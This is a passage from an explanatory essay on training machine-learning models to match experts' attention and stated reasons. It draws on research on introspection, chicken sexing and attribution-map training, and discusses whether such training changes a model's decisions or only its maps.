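With four patches and equal weights of 0.25, this comes to 2δ. If the model instead matches a gaze map that puts 0.7 on one patch and 0.1 on each of the others, the result is about 1.39δ. The model loses nearly a third of its ability to detect the signal because it relies mostly on one patch instead of averaging all four. Real patches carry overlapping information, so the actual loss would be smaller. With a small enough λ, training on the diagnosis could prevent most of it.

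Rewarding the model instead for spreading its attention evenly would set the same target for every image, with or without disease, and that target would contain nothing learned from an expert. The model would still have to learn the hard part, which is what texture to look for, and a map of locations can't specify that.

Feedback on results can teach people this cue to some extent. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) trained 15 people with no medical background over nine sessions. After each mammogram, they told the person its category but never where to look. Twelve of the 15 improved on every kind of abnormal mammogram, including those with no visible lesion.

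## Can experts say which cues they use?

Raat and colleagues taught people to recognise abnormal mammograms without telling them what to look for. If experts could name the cues they use, developers could train a model on what to look for as well as where. But an expert's stated reasons can be wrong in several ways.

Suppose a radiologist calls a nodule harmless and gives its smooth edge as the reason. The patient's youth may also have affected the judgment, but the radiologist thought it too obvious to mention unless asked. The texture of the surrounding tissue may have counted too, in a way the radiologist could not describe even if asked. And the smooth edge may have made no difference, with the radiologist mentioning it because textbooks do.

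If a radiologist leaves a cue out of a rationale, a model trained on that rationale cannot learn the cue from it. A rationale may also cite a cue that did not affect the decision, such as a nodule's smooth edge. This misdescribes how the radiologist decided, but it is less harmful than it sounds, because a smooth edge may still be good evidence that the nodule is harmless.

### Stockings on a table

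Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. In one experiment, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when interviewers asked about it directly.

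People also reported being influenced by things that had no effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some versions made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

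A third experiment shows why agreement with a suggested cause is weak evidence. Students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent. The pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. When the researchers suggested the pairs as a cause, about a third of students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them, but these were not necessarily the students who had been influenced. For each answer, the researchers divided the number of students who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had actually been influenced. If 20 of 100 students gave an answer after seeing the pair, compared with 10 of 100 who had not seen it, the pair influenced about 10. If 24 students then said it had influenced them, the ratio would be 240%. The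 actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgement are mostly working out what would plausibly have caused it. If so, an outsider who knows only the general situation should be able to explain the judgement equally well. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had women read a job applicant's file and make four judgements about the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during the interview. The women then said how much each fact had affected each judgement. Outsiders who had not seen the file made the same estimates.

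| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation of the women's reports with the real effects | Correlation of the women's reports with the outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the women and the outsiders were right about which cues affected the judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count. On the other three judgements, the women's reports were close to the outsiders' guesses and far from the truth. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose a stricter test, in which a report counts as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

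The test is good, but this experiment is a weak basis for a general conclusion. Each correlation compares group averages over only five facts, so chance could change it a lot, and averages can hide individuals who knew their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. They add that the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that people may often have been right to say something else mattered more.

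### Reports made during the task

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that a report's accuracy depends on what the person is asked and when. In their model, people can report what they are holding in short-term memory (now more often called working memory). For example, someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point hold 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can report it. But when people add 3 and 4, they simply recall the answer, so they have no intermediate step to report.

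People who are asked later, or asked about something they never had in mind, have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's review required such inferences. For example, a student who has read one version of a story cannot remember how the other version would have felt. The same seems true of the stocking experiment, where each passer-by saw one table once and could not have learned from a single choice that people tend to prefer the right-hand side.

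People report a rule much more accurately when they state it while using it. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave for placing a card matched the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. These tasks were simple, though, and people probably kept the rule in mind throughout.

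The two sides also disagree about psychologist Norman Maier's 1931 experiment, in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the moving cord had helped. Some people had first seen a hint known to be useless, and all of them credited that hint instead. Nisbett and Wilson take this to mean that even the correct reports may have been guesses. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned Maier's hint. The others said the solution had come to them all at once, so the hint may have been in their minds too briefly for them to remember it. This explains the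 omissions well, but it doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint over the useful one.

Ben Newell and David Shanks extend this defence of self-reports in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), arguing that many claims of unconscious influence rest on poor tests of awareness. A good test, they argue, should ask about the information that drove the decision, as soon as possible afterwards, in a way that helps people recall what they know and gives them no reason to hide it. They suggest that people in the stockings study examined the pairs in order and favoured the later one when they could find no difference. Position would then matter only because it determined the order, so a person who denied choosing by position and said that the last pair had seemed slightly better would be giving a fair account of the decision.

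Ericsson and Simon's reply to Nisbett and Wilson is less reassuring about experts. They say that as people practise a skill, its steps become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory. People then perform the skill about ten times faster but can no longer report the steps. Recognising a familiar pattern may take less than a tenth of a second and leave only the result to report. A trainee who works slowly through a film may therefore be able to give a fuller account of the evidence than a specialist who sees the answer at once.

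This suggests that experts should give rationales by speaking while they work, as the REFLACX radiologists did when they dictated their reports. But a radiology report mainly lists findings, and asking experts to explain their reasons as well can change how they think, according to Ericsson and Simon. They expect saying thoughts aloud to slow people down slightly but not to change their thinking.

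Developers should also be careful not to assume that a cue is irrelevant because an expert didn't mention it. Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist, Karl Duncker, who thought a verbal record reliable "only for what it positively contains". Ross and colleagues penalised a model for using parts of the input that an expert had marked as irrelevant. If developers instead penalise the model for using anything the expert did not mention, it may lose cues the expert was using.

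### What the chicken sexers knew

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males within hours of hatching, because males lay no eggs but still need feeding. Professional sexers inspect a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the chick's rear opening. They sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. The skill is a favourite example of knowledge that people cannot put into words. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that expert sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide.

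In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the part that mattered in each of 18 published pictures of male and female chicks. Biederman had looked at the pictures on and off for almost two decades without working out the difference. Once the two psychologists knew where to look, they saw that the bead usually bulged outwards in males and was flat or curved inwards in females. Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

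They turned the rule into a one-page sheet. It told readers how to find the bead, and said that a male's looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, while a female's looks flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Reading it took about a minute. People with no experience sorted the pictures before and after reading the sheet, and five professionals sorted the same pictures:

| Who sorted the pictures | Correct | Correct, adjusted for how common each type is |
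|---|---|---|
| Beginners, before the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Beginners, after the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

A comparison group that sorted the pictures twice without the sheet got slightly worse. The sheet also changed which pictures the beginners found difficult. The correlation between their accuracy on each picture and the professionals' accuracy rose from 0.21 before they read the sheet to 0.82 afterwards.

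The professionals tended to fail where the shape of the bead was misleading, which is good evidence that they were using shape. All five misjudged one female whose bead curved inwards but looked rounded in the photograph.

The beginners had not learned the whole job in a minute. The pictures came from a collection meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. With a live chick, a professional can gently squeeze the bead to make its shape clearer. Biederman and Shiffrar also found the rule by studying the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the beginners might have done worse on new ones.

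The study is encouraging in one way for anyone who wants to train models on experts' reasons, because a skill thought to be inexpressible could largely be put into words once someone looked for the cue. Some sexers had already partly described the cue, calling males "round" and females "pointy".

But asking the sexers how they did it would probably have produced a worse account. They talked about learning many "types". One said there were 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over 1,000. None of the five professionals remembered seeing a simple diagram of the shapes during training. They had learned by sorting live chicks and having experts check the results. Biederman and Shiffrar think the types do matter for rare chicks whose beads are hard to read, so this account wasn't false, but it was a poor way to teach the common cases.

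Carlson's circles were more useful than the talk of types because they showed the psychologists where to look, but the psychologists still had to work out what to look for. A model trained only to attend to the circled region would likewise have to learn the difference in shape from the labels.

### Working out the weights from the decisions

Researchers can also infer which cues an expert uses from the expert's decisions. They give the expert many cases described by the same list of cues and fit an equation that predicts the expert's rating:

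rating = c + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is a cue, such as a company's earnings growth, and each w is the weight the expert appears to give it. Suppose a stockbroker rates four companies, with growth and debt each either good (+1) or bad (−1):

| Growth | Debt | Broker A's rating | Broker B's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 8 | 9 |
| Good | Bad | 6 | 5 |
| Bad | Good | 4 | 3 |
| Bad | Bad | 2 | 3 |

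Broker A's ratings fit the equation exactly, with c = 5 and weights of 2 for growth and 1 for debt. If A claims to treat the two as equally important, the claim doesn't match the ratings. Broker B cares about debt only when growth is good. No pair of weights can describe this, so the equation needs an extra term for the combination, w₁₂x₁x₂.

Real experts can be like B. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate the prospects of shares using 11 factors from standard financial reports. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors. Slovic thought the method could give experts insight into their own thinking and help to teach beginners. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman later proposed it to investment researchers in *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, but warned that their own experiment was only an illustration.

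When researchers compare these weights with the ones experts state, they usually find a poor match. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed such studies in 1971, mostly of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed a comparison. Nisbett and Wilson accept this but were more struck that almost all the studies found some agreement, which they had rarely seen elsewhere. They suspect that the experts were reciting their training. A psychologist who has learned that a high score on a certain scale indicates schizophrenia can say so without any insight into how they made a particular diagnosis. They suggest asking stockbrokers to estimate a colleague's weights as well as their own. If the estimates for the colleague predict a broker's own decisions just as well, the broker's answers show only knowledge of the profession.

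That distinction may not matter much for training a model, because a correct textbook rule is useful to the model whether or not the expert learned it by introspection.

The form of the question may also explain part of the mismatch. Broker B has no good answer to "how much weight do you give debt?" The 1979 paper *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that equations fitted to people's judgements reproduced those judgements better than the weights people stated. But when people described a policy of adding up the cues, the equations and the stated weights made very similar predictions. Newell and Shanks add that people can often recognise their own weights in a list of several people's, even when they are bad at stating them.

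Fitted weights can mislead too. If growth and debt always went together in the cases a broker saw, the ratings could not separate their weights, just as the COVID-19 films could not separate the cloudy lung from the printed letter. An equation can also predict well without describing how the expert thinks. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, reports that equations fitted to experts' judgements predict the real outcome better than the experts do. One likely reason is that an equation applies the same weights every time, while a person's judgement varies from case to case. But Dawes also argues that equations with random weights can beat human judges, so good predictions do not prove that researchers have found the expert's own weights.

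### What people see in a face

A fitted equation can only include cues that a researcher thought to list. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, avoided this limit by starting from raw images. They studied American judges who decide whether a defendant should wait for trial in jail, a decision that by law should depend on the risk the defendant poses. They trained a network to predict the decision from the defendant's mug shot alone. Judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, but the mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that could be predicted. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of detention and the quarter with the lowest, but by only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

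Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the network was using, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program alter mug shots so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell while the face changed as little as possible. They showed the pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher predicted risk of detention and learned whether they were right. Their accuracy rose from a little above 50% to nearly 70%. When asked what the difference was, many said that one face looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and people noticed that one face was wider or puffier.

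Judges were more likely to release defendants who were well-groomed or heavy-faced. The best-groomed quarter of defendants had a detention rate 5.5 percentage points lower than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter had a rate 7 points lower than the least heavy-faced. Both patterns were new to people who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society. Those people did not make the decisions, so the judges may still have been aware of the patterns. But a rationale written by someone in the field would probably have left both features out.

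In a separate experiment, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked ordinary people to play the part of a judge. Participants were more likely to detain a defendant whose picture had been randomly altered to look less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. This shows an effect only on these participants, and Ludwig and Mullainathan do not claim to have shown that grooming or face shape causes real judges to decide differently.

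A cue that people find hard to describe can also be part of a real skill. In *Face-Information Sampling in Super-Recognizers* (2022), James Dunn and colleagues tracked the eyes of 37 super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, and 68 other people. The super-recognisers made more fixations, spread them more widely over the face and looked less at the eyes. They did better even when they could see only a small area around the point they were looking at, so their advantage did not depend on taking in the whole face at once. In a 2025 follow-up, the team reconstructed what each person had seen and gave it to face-recognition networks. The networks matched faces better using what the super-recognisers had seen, even when the amount of visible face was the same. Tracking the super-recognisers' gaze therefore captured useful information without anyone having to describe it,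 but did not reveal which features they were using.

The shape of a chick's bead and the grooming of a defendant both seem to have influenced experts who had not clearly described these cues. The bead is a good cue because it predicts the chick's sex, which hatcheries could check by cutting open a chick whose sex was in doubt. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively treat the influence of the face as judicial error because differences in the defendants' actual risk did not seem to explain it. A cue that is easy to state can also mislead. Before reading the sheet, most beginners in the chick study apparently assumed that a prominent bead meant a male, so they misjudged the females with large beads.

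## Does the training change the decision or only the map?

Training a model on even a perfect record of the cues an expert used might not change how the model decides. An agreement loss depends on one measurement of the model, such as an attribution map. Training can bring that measurement closer to the expert's record while the model keeps using the same cues.

A class activation map, a common kind of attribution map for images, splits the model's score for each answer into contributions from different parts of the image. Suppose a model relies entirely on the letter printed on an X-ray:

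| Answer | Lungs | Letter | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| No pneumonia | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model favours pneumonia by 2 points. Suppose training adds 10 points to the lungs' contribution to both answers. The totals become 13 and 11. The margin is still 2, so the model gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence. But the map for pneumonia shows 10 for the lungs and 3 for the letter. The gaze penalty falls and a radiologist would find the map reassuring, although the diagnosis still depends only on the letter.

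In *Divisive Decisions*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) deliberately produced misleading maps by training image classifiers with a false "human" map that marked the edges of every image. On chest X-rays and pictures of faces, the maps for the correct answer moved towards the edges without harming performance. They then subtracted the map for the wrong answer from the map for the right one, which cancels anything the two have in common. In their example images, the resulting map again highlighted the chest and the area around the eyes.

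Training on the subtracted map should close this loophole, but it helped on only one of three tasks. Compared with ordinary training on the map for the right answer, it raised AUC for detecting computer-generated faces from 0.602 to 0.651. AUC fell from 0.866 to 0.857 on chest X-rays and from 0.786 to 0.770 on fake irises, where results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. All these models learned from human maps, so the comparison doesn't measure what the human maps contributed.

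### Matching the highlighted words

Ferreira and colleagues looked for the same problem in their film-review classifiers, which judge whether a text is positive or negative. They trained with the joint loss, using rationales built from people's phrase annotations, and repeated each kind of training 15 times from different random starting points.

They measured agreement by calculating how often a map ranked a randomly chosen rationale word above a randomly chosen other word, so 50% is chance. Training the attention weights in the top layer raised agreement from 35.6% to 78.6%. They then checked the same models with DecompX, a method that traces each word's contribution through the whole network and was not used in the training. Agreement measured this way went from 58.5% to 58.4%. With ALTI, another whole-network method, it rose only from 59.0% to 64.5%.

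The attention weights came to match the rationales only in the top layer. The lower layers have already mixed information from the whole sentence into each word's representation, so the top layer can attend to "dull" while using information from other words in the sentence.

Ferreira and colleagues also tried training two maps that cover the whole network: attention rollout, which combines all the layers' attention weights, and input times gradient. With the joint loss, neither map changed much, because the researchers chose the settings that classified best, and these left the agreement loss high. So they forced a match by changing the problem to

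minimise L_task, subject to L_agreement ≤ b

They set b close to the lowest agreement loss the model could reach when it trained on nothing else. The table gives the match with human rationales and the F1 scores, with a simple average for the four outside collections of reviews:

| Training | Match of the trained map | Match by DecompX | F1, same source | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
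| Labels only | – | 58.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Top-layer attention, joint loss | 78.6 | 58.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Attention rollout, joint loss | 28.7 | 58.6 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Input times gradient, joint loss | 53.8 | 58.0 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Top-layer attention, forced | 87.6 | 57.6 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Attention rollout, forced | 89.1 | 76.9 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Input times gradient, forced | 81.5 | 61.3 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

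Forcing attention rollout to match the words people had chosen made the model rely more on those words, but lowered its performance by about 3 points on the original source and 2 on the others. Forcing the gradient map to match lowered performance by about 8 points on the other sources. Forcing the top layer to match had little effect on DecompX or on performance on the original source, as one would expect if the model could satisfy the penalty in the top layer alone.

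The joint loss on top-layer attention improved results on other sources by about a point. Greater reliance on the words humans chose can't easily explain this, because the DecompX figure did not change. More than half of the gain came from one collection of film reviews, on which the ordinary models' results varied widely between runs. The extra loss seems mainly to have made bad runs less common.

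The forced results are weaker evidence that relying on human reasons does harm. For attention rollout, the target gave every highlighted word the same weight and every other word none, and people presumably don't weigh words that way. A better target might have reduced accuracy less.

Attention is sometimes more closely tied to the answer. *Gaze Heads*, a 2026 paper on vision-language models, identifies sets of attention heads, units that each compute their own attention weights. It reports that pointing the top 100 of these heads at a different part of a picture makes the model describe that part instead. Some families of models had no comparable set. Where such heads exist, a penalty on them might change decisions more than a penalty on the top layer would, but the experiment redirected attention in already trained models and did not train them to match people.

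### Random targets

A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the human map. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They used a benchmark in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. For example, "tennis" might be the usual answer to sports questions in the training data but not in the test data. A model that guesses from the question alone will then do badly.

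Training a model to be sensitive to the regions people considered important raised its accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Using the regions people considered unimportant raised it to 48.0%, and using random regions raised it to 48.1%. The researchers then replaced the maps with a penalty that lowered the scores of all answers, right or wrong, on 1% of the training data, and accuracy reached 48.9%.

All these methods made the model fit its training data less closely. This helped on a test where patterns learned in training led to wrong answers. But on the standard version of the benchmark, where those patterns still worked, training on human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra losses act as regularisation, meaning they keep the model from fitting its training data too closely.

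Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, found much the same with text. They trained two language models, BERT and DeBERTa, to recognise sentiment, hate speech and people's stance on an issue. For each text, they replaced the human rationale with an equal number of random words, avoiding those that people had highlighted where possible. The random words often improved performance as much as the human rationales. The gains were largest when the models had only 100 or 200 training examples, when overfitting is most likely.

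To test the regularisation explanation, the researchers shuffled the labels so that a model could fit the training data only by memorising it. Models without an attention penalty began to overfit after about 70 to 100 training steps. The penalised models did not, and their training curves looked much alike whether the attention target was human rationales or random words.

But random targets don't always do as well. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined a map-matching term with terms that trained the model on altered pictures. The model had to answer correctly from the important regions alone, and become unsure when only the unimportant regions were left. On computer-drawn scenes with a different mix of answers in testing than in training, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 43.8%. With random regions it fell to 33.3%, so the content of the target mattered.

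But the important regions in those scenes came from the drawing program's exact outlines, not from people. On photographs with human attention maps, the gain was smaller, from 28.8% to 31.2%, while random regions gave 27.5%.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model was really using the regions a map marked as important, by keeping or removing those regions. Among maps that passed this test, answers with the most human-like maps were right about 90% of the time, and those with the least human-like maps about 12.5%. For maps that failed, resemblance to the human map had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

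### The punctuation test

Regularisation discourages memorising in general, but a model can easily learn a strong shortcut without memorising anything. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore added a shortcut to a set of 500 film reviews. In a chosen share of the reviews, they changed the end-of-sentence punctuation to exclamation marks in positive reviews and question marks in negative ones.

They then tested the models on unaltered reviews and on reviews with the punctuation flipped, so that positive reviews had question marks and negative ones had exclamation marks. A model that relies on punctuation will get the flipped reviews wrong. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over three runs, for the losses the researchers examined most closely (squared error for BERT and absolute error for DeBERTa):

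| Model and share of reviews altered | Flipped: no penalty | Flipped: random words | Flipped: human words | Unaltered: no penalty | Unaltered: random words | Unaltered: human words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 25% | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| BERT, 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| BERT, 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, 25% | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
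| DeBERTa, 50% | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| DeBERTa, 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Human words beat random words on the flipped reviews in every row. The random words never included the planted punctuation, so both targets penalised attention to it. The human words' advantage must therefore come from something else, most likely from directing the model to useful evidence.

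With 75% of the reviews altered, human rationales raised BERT's score on unaltered reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but BERT still got nearly every flipped review wrong. It had learned more about the words, but it still relied on the punctuation shortcut when the two conflicted. A larger λ helped on the flipped reviews, but the choice of loss mattered too. With squared error, DeBERTa's scores were identical for human-chosen and random words.

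Herrewijnen and colleagues also applied SHAP, an attribution method that estimates each word's contribution by comparing the model's outputs when different words are present. The SHAP maps did not reflect the improvement on the flipped reviews, which is also a reason for caution about Ferreira and colleagues' results. If an independent map doesn't change, the decision may not have changed, or the map may not show the change. Changing the punctuation and checking the answer is a more direct test of whether the decision changed.

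### Better maps without better diagnoses

The radiology papers on gaze did not test models on films where the hospital predicts the diagnosis. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, ran a similar test with marked regions instead of gaze. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart in films from two sources. In the training data, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one source, and in the test data 90% came from the other. The marked region was a circle that left out the edges of the film.

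In a second experiment, the shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam, which predicted pneumonia in training and predicted its absence in the test. Boxes marked the signs of pneumonia. The table gives averages over ten runs for training on labels alone and for four of the methods they tried. "Overlap" is between the attribution map and the marked region:

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
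|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| GradMask, a similar penalty | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Scrambled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

ActDiff gives the network each film and a copy with the pixels outside the marked region scrambled, and penalises any difference between the network's internal summaries of the two. For pneumonia, it raised AUC from 0.20 to 0.68. The starting AUC was far below chance because the shortcut had reversed. Yet the overlap between the network's map and the marked region fell from 0.05 to 0.02, so anyone judging the networks by their maps would have rejected the best one. The overlap also fell under two other attribution methods, including one that blanks out parts of the film.

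Viviano and colleagues found that better maps went with better predictions in artificial images, where the shortcut was a small box in the corner. On real X-rays, the network may use a confounder inside the marked region. Its maps can then improve without its accuracy improving, even if the training has worked as intended.

ActDiff protected against the shortcut, but it lowered AUC from 0.76 to 0.60 when the direction of the beam didn't predict pneumonia. A hospital that used it when there was no shortcut to remove would get a worse model.

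### Which reasons help

Developers can make a model's decision depend on its map by hiding everything outside the map from the part of the model that decides. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) used a model with two parts, one that selects words and another that answers from those words alone. If the first part leaves out something important, the second can't make up for it. On questions about short passages, this model answered 67.0% correctly after training on human rationales, compared with 68.1% for an ordinary model that read the whole passage.

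The rationales themselves were often useful. When the researchers gave the ordinary model only the sentences people had chosen, its accuracy rose to 74%. The advantage disappeared once they had removed about 40% of the chosen words, but adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. So a rationale that includes too much is safer than one that leaves something out. This is a problem if experts often fail to mention cues they use.

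When the model saw only the human rationale, it answered about a quarter of the questions wrong. It would have answered 27% of those correctly with the whole passage. Carton and colleagues tried training only on the rationales that led to the right answer, but this didn't help, possibly because it left too little training data.

The best model selected whole sentences, was penalized more for leaving out a human-chosen word than for adding an extra one, and marked the selected words without hiding the rest. It reached 71.2%. The same approach gained about one point on checking facts against Wikipedia. Its 0.4-point gain on judging whether one sentence follows from another could be chance. But this model can still read the unmarked words, so the marks are no longer proof of which words it uses.

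It would be useful to know in advance which rationales are worth training on. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, tested an obvious candidate, which is how well a model does with the rationale alone:

confidence in the correct answer from the full text − confidence from the rationale alone

A result near zero means that the rationale is enough for the model. Kamp and colleagues expected training on such rationales to help most, but found no reliable relationship across tasks. Attention training improved the average score in 6 to 8 of 14 task versions, depending on which of four models they used. BERT improved by 14% at recognising arguments on new topics, compared with 1% on familiar ones. The comparison models had no attention penalty, so some of the gains may again come from regularisation.

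### A minimum fair test

To find out whether expert attention has changed a decision, researchers first need to know how much any target would have helped. They can train four models that differ only in the target: none, random regions, an expert's map from a different case, and the expert's map for the right case. If A is accuracy on data where the shortcut fails, the total gain splits into three parts:

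A(real) − A(none) = [A(random) − A(none)] + [A(shuffled) − A(random)] + [A(real) − A(shuffled)]

The first bracket is the effect of having a target at all, and the second is the value of knowing where experts usually look, such as at the lungs. Only the third depends on what the expert saw in the particular case. In Shrestha and colleagues' experiment, random regions accounted for 8.0 of the 8.1 points gained. For BERT with 75% of the reviews altered, random words accounted for only 0.02 of the 0.28 gained on unaltered reviews.

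For chest X-rays, shuffled maps are a stricter control than random ones because the images all have a similar layout. Sarch and colleagues and Knights both used shuffled human attention as a control. Each target also needs its own search for the best λ. Otherwise, the real map may do better only because the researchers tuned the training for it.

Next, researchers should compare the models using an attribution method that the training did not use, preferably one that covers the whole network. If only the trained map improves, as with top-layer attention in Ferreira and colleagues' study, the model has probably learned to satisfy the penalty. This check isn't conclusive on its own, since SHAP missed a real change in the punctuation test.

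The most important test is to change the input and see how the answer changes. If the training worked, altering the shortcut should affect the answer less than it did before training, and removing the evidence the expert used should affect it more. A deleted word or a blank patch can change the answer just because it looks unnatural, so a realistic swap is better where possible. Researchers also need to make edits of the same size elsewhere in the input as controls, like the random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between COVID-19 X-rays.

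*UNMASK* (2026) describes an efficient way to choose which cues to edit in text. The method selects training examples that contain a suspicious cue but have a correct label that contradicts it. If the model gives the label that usually goes with the cue more often on these examples than on examples without the cue, the researchers edit the cue and check whether the answer changes.

A model may use the right region and still misread it, so accuracy in a new setting needs a separate test. Ying and colleagues scored about 100 models on how they responded when important or unimportant regions were missing. These scores predicted accuracy on changed test data no better than ordinary accuracy did.

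Herrewijnen and colleagues come closest to the full test. They used random targets, an independent attribution method and altered punctuation, but only three runs per setting and no shuffled rationales. An equivalent test for radiologists' gaze would be to train the four models on films in which the printed letter predicts pneumonia, then swap the letters and, separately, replace the cloudy patch with healthy lung. If training on the real gaze map changes the decision, the resulting model should respond less to the letter and more to the patch than the model trained on a gaze map from another patient's film.

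## Telling a better-than-human cue from a shortcut

Swapping the letters on X-rays is a good test because everyone agrees that a printed letter is a shortcut. Often nobody knows what an unexpected cue represents. If a model's diagnoses depend on a part of the film that no radiologist inspects, the model may have found a sign of disease that radiologists overlook or another shortcut, and an agreement reward discourages it from using either.

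Developers will probably face this problem more often as models improve. In image recognition, the most accurate networks already rely on less human-like cues than some weaker ones.

### More accurate, less like people

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared people with 84 networks that name the objects in photographs, using images from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players picked out the parts of a photograph they thought mattered most, and a program tried to name the object from those parts alone. The maps are rationales, not gaze maps, and the players were not specialists.

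For each network, Fel and colleagues computed how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, then correlated this attribution map with the players' map. They divided the result by the agreement between two halves of the group of players, so a network scoring 100% would match people as well as people match each other. The closest match, DenseNet121, scored 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to match people less. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which was only 63% accurate. Half of the networks did no better than a single fixed map, the average of all the players' maps, which mostly highlights the centre of the picture.

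Fel and colleagues also compared people's decisions with the networks', which helps because an attribution map can be misleading. They showed 199 people pictures with only some of the important pixels visible and gave them about half a second to decide whether each contained an animal. They gave the networks the same pictures and measured how accuracy rose as more of the important pixels were visible. On this measure too, the more accurate networks resembled people less.

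*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, including 111 that were about as accurate as people and four that were more accurate. The match with human maps rose with accuracy among the weaker networks but fell steeply with accuracy among the stronger ones. The researchers found a similar reversal when they used the networks to predict the activity of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects.

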